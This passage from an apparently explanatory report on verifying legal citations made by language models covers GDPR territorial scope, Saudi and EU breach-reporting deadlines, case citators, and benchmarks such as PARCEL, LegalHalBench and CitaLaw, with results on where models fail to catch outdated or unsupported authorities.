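| The clinic offers its services to people there | No | Yes |
| The GDPR applies | No | Yes |

The tourist's nationality makes no difference because, as Privacy World's *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion* points out, the rule does not depend on citizenship, residence or any other legal status. A model that associates "European patient" with the GDPR would get the first question wrong and the second one right. So would a model that cites the GDPR for every question about privacy, and only a comparison with other pairs of questions could distinguish the two.

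A lookup can produce the text of Article 3, but deciding whether it applies takes judgement, because small changes to the facts can matter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, covers the "establishment criterion" and the "targeting criterion" separately in its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019). The targeting criterion requires the organisation to target people in the Union intentionally, according to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra territoriality* (2019). If a patient flies home to Germany and telephones the Riyadh clinic with one question, the clinic has probably not targeted anyone there. But if the clinic sends her home with a device that reports on her daily activity, it may be monitoring behaviour within the Union.

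HSF Kramer also notes that Article 3 is a test of each processing activity, not of the organisation as a whole. Suppose the tourist had come to Riyadh for planned surgery, booked from Berlin on the German website. The GDPR could then cover the booking data even if it did not cover the surgery records. The question "Does the GDPR apply to this clinic?" therefore has no single answer, so it is the wrong question to ask a model.

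### Where the breach deadline comes from

Suppose someone steals the clinic's patient records, and the manager asks how soon the clinic has to report the theft. Saudi law presumably covers the records of both groups of patients, since the clinic handles them all in Riyadh, but a checker should confirm this in the law's scope provision.

Alrajeh's study noted that the 72-hour deadline under Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law is in the implementing regulations. Someone who searches only the statute might conclude that there is no deadline. The checker has to notice that the statute delegates the matter and then open the regulations. Because the regulations add to the statute without displacing it, a full answer cites the statute for the duty and the regulations for the time limit.

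The 72-hour deadline in Article 33 of the GDPR also applies for the patients in Germany. Neither law overrides the other, so the clinic may have to report the same theft to authorities in two countries.

The two deadlines are the same length, so this is a poor question for a test that grades only the number. The answer "72 hours, under Article 33 of the GDPR" for the tourist's records would have the right number but cite a law that doesn't apply. The manager would then report the theft to a European regulator, which has no role in the matter, and might not tell the Saudi regulator in time.

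### Citators

The sixth step is to find out what has happened to an authority since it appeared. For American cases, a citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and labels how each one treated it. The main citators are Shepard's (on LexisNexis), KeyCite (on Westlaw) and BCite (on Bloomberg Law). Legal editors at all three companies read the later decisions, and the citators use coloured flags and similar signals to warn of negative treatment.

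The labels have very different consequences for someone who wants to rely on the case. "Overruled" usually means that the case is no longer good law on that point. "Criticized" means that a later court disliked the reasoning, but the case may still bind other courts. A case that a later court has only "distinguished" remains good law, but anyone with facts like those in the later case should take care. A lawyer can therefore use a flag to find which decisions to read, but still has to decide whether they affect the point at issue.

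Citators also make mistakes. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes comparisons by Taylor in 2000 and Hellyer in 2018, which found that commercial citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Demir and Canbaz used Hellyer's corrected labels to build a test for language models. The test has 239 pairs, each made up of an earlier case and a later one that cites it. In ten of the pairs, a citator had reported a negative treatment where there was none. In 46, experts would accept more than one label, so careful editors can reasonably disagree.

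The models read the paragraphs in which a later court discusses the earlier case, then chose a label for how the court treated it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate when the labels were merged into five groups, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini was the most accurate with the detailed labels, at 67.7%. In the most serious group, cases that a later court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated, Gemini missed nine of 30. That is too many for a service that lawyers would rely on alone. The real task is also harder, because it includes finding the later case and the relevant paragraphs, which the researchers gave the models.

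Many people have no access to a citator. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener, which is free, doesn't show whether a case is still good law, and that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. Someone without a lawyer can often confirm that a case exists but has no easy way to learn that a higher court has overruled it. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers judgments from all the country's courts, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search there is enough to confirm whether a case exists.

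### When the record of replacements has gaps

A database of amendments does for statutes and standards some of what a citator does for cases, but it may be incomplete. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when a model checks citations with the help of such a record. They used 48 internet standards that a newer one had replaced, with the publisher's own index as the answer key. For each replacement, they wrote a question asking which document specifies a certain technology on a certain date, and four kinds of answer for the model to check:

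- an answer that cites the old standard after its replacement, which is wrong;
- an answer that cites the new standard on the same date, which is right;
- an answer that cites the old standard at a date before the replacement existed, which is also right;
- an answer that cites a different old standard, which a newer one has updated without replacing, and which is therefore still in force.

The three correct answers are controls, which show whether a model catches the wrong answer by comparing dates and documents or just by objecting to anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters objected to 42 of the 48 wrong answers and to 43 of the 48 that were correct on their date, so its objections did not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

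Four other models took the main test. They always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. When they also had a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. A simple lookup would have caught all 48, so we can learn little about the models from this result.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so the replaced standards appeared to be in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each model caught for each of four ways of presenting the incomplete record.

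| Model | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the record than without it, although they were given the same two texts both times. The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. In one pair, the newer document's title, "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", shows that RFC 1142 no longer governs, but Gemini still approved the citation to RFC 1142 when the record listed it as in force.

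The models caught far fewer errors when the record truthfully said "No replacement recorded" than they did from the texts alone, so false information in the record can't be the whole explanation. They may have reasonably assumed that a record is complete unless someone says otherwise. That would explain why the warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the models. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude recovered to its earlier level, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for a significant result.

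The warning also caused false alarms. Without it, Gemini and GPT-5.5 never mistook an update for a replacement when the record listed the updated standards as still in force. With it, they did so in 6 and 8 of the 48 cases, the same as when they had only the texts. The models seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing one against the other. Some of these false alarms are defensible, since a few updates introduce a new version of a protocol that a reader might well prefer.

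Most of the models also failed to report the conflict between the record and the texts. When Shah and colleagues added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons a model could give, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

These results suggest running the lookup and the model separately. The lookup would catch the 24 errors that remained in the record, and Gemini, reading only the texts, would catch 23 of the other 24, for 47 out of 48. When Gemini read the incomplete record and the texts together, it caught 25. A person would have to review the extra false alarms, but catching nearly twice as many errors is well worth that work.

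Statutes may be harder to check than internet standards. A new internet standard usually has nearly the same title as the old one and repeats much of its abstract, which strongly suggests that it is a replacement. When the titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 errors from the texts alone. The old Chinese Security Law and the Civil Code that replaced it have little in common on the surface, so a model might not guess the connection from their texts. All the test errors also involved a standard that a newer one had replaced completely, while legislatures often amend a single section.

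### Comparing the text with the claim

Once the checker has the right version of the right provision, the last step is to decide whether it supports the claim. Language models can do this well when the claim is short and they are given the source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a benchmark called PARCEL from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. It has 3,396 one-line descriptions of these decisions, like those lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. A quarter are accurate, half contradict the decision, and a quarter add something that the decision does not mention.

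Seven models read the full decision and labelled each description as supported, refuted or not found. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time, and all but one of the models reached at least 90%. Overall, the models accepted as supported 15.4% of the descriptions that added something the decision didn't mention, compared with 4.3% of those that contradicted it. Llama 3.3, the weakest model, accepted 49% of the additions. The additions that were hardest to catch mentioned a relevant precedent that the court had not cited.

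In one example, a description refers to a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the section number of the traffic law, but at least six of the seven models accepted the description, apparently because they had learned what the section covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the decision. A lawyer might disagree, since the claim follows from the decision and the statute together, and Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that a strict grader will reject legitimate inferences. Still, the example shows that models use law learned in training even when told to rely on a text. They would accept a claim based on a famous rule in the same way, even if the cited case never mentions that rule.

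Another test gave much worse results. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that writes legal answers and then checks each statement against its source. Two people with legal training labelled 148 statements as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited, without seeing the system's labels. The system's label matched theirs on only 45.8% of the statements where the two agreed. It was better at detecting that a statement had a problem than at identifying the problem. The sample contained equal numbers of statements with each of the system's labels, so it had more difficult statements than ordinary answers would. Still, the contrast with PARCEL's 97% suggests that models are better at spotting an error researchers planted in a single sentence than at judging degrees of support in a real answer.

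### What the benchmarks leave out

PARCEL gives the model one decision and tests only whether the description matches it. It doesn't cover where the user is or what happened to them, so it can't show whether the decision applies. Two Chinese benchmarks start from questions, so they come closer to testing the whole procedure.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduced LegalHalBench, a benchmark of 1,988 questions with answers and statutes that legal experts reviewed or courts supplied. One score is the share of cited statutes whose name, article number and content are all correct. Another measures, from 0 to 10, how relevant the statutes are to the question, and a third measures how truthful the answer's legal claims are.

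A high truthfulness score is no reason to trust a model's citations. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.9 out of 10 for truthfulness but got fewer than 1% of its statutes entirely right. GPT-4o got 16% right, and a model the researchers trained to cite statutes got 38%. A model can evidently give sound general advice without being able to recite the law behind it.

The relevance score would catch a road safety law cited in an answer about inheritance, which is Hu and colleagues' own example of a wrong citation. It would probably not catch the 30-day appeal rule, because that rule is highly relevant to a question about appeals. They also chose the areas of law by how common they are, which is sensible for a test of everyday questions but makes the benchmark a poor way to find out whether models overlook rare laws.

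*CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 500 questions from the public and 500 from China's bar examination. Its software retrieves real statutes and cases, and attaches each statute to the sentence in the model's answer that most resembles it. Another model then scores how well the statute supports that sentence. For cases, it compares the circumstances, the illegal acts and the court's decision separately, which comes closer to testing whether a precedent fits the facts.

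The software attaches the citations, so a model gets a citation score even when it answers without seeing any law. On the public's questions, Llama 3 scored 67 out of 100 without seeing any law and 87 when it had read the retrieved statutes first. The score measures how well a sentence matches a statute and does not show that the model chose the statute or used it. DISC-LawLLM, which did the scoring, was also one of the nine models that Zhang and colleagues compared.

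The table compares what the three benchmarks score at each stage of the procedure. It draws partly on a similar comparison of LegalHalBench and CitaLaw by Taranukhin and Shwartz.

| Condition | LegalHalBench | CitaLaw | PARCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Yes | Supplied by the software | Supplied by the researchers |
| It is on topic | Yes | Through retrieval | Supplied by the researchers |
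| It supports the claim | Through the truthfulness of the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Right place and date | Only as far as the questions fix them | Only as far as the questions fix them | No |
| The facts meet its conditions | Only as far as the reference answers reflect them | Partly, for cases | No |
| No other rule displaces it | No separate score | No | No |
| Still good law | No separate score | No | No |

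Article 33 of the GDPR supports the sentence "the clinic must report the breach within 72 hours". The methods in CitaLaw and PARCEL would therefore accept the citation both for the tourist treated in Riyadh and for the patients in Germany.

Some benchmarks cover conditions that these three omit. *CaseFacts* (2026) has models label claims about US Supreme Court cases as supported, refuted or overruled, so it covers how later decisions treated a case. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which covers Chinese law, has a separate category for hierarchy errors, such as applying a lower-level law that conflicts with a higher one.

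A benchmark's terms can suggest that it tests whether a law governs when it doesn't. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for long Chinese research reports, scores the "applicability" of each citation, which it defines as whether the source supports the claim rather than merely sharing its topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* gives the model only a paragraph and the text of the cited document, so "on point" can't take account of a later decision that overruled that document. Before relying on a benchmark's score, a reader should check whether the grader saw the user's location, the date and the competing rules. A grader that saw none of these can't have tested whether the law governs.
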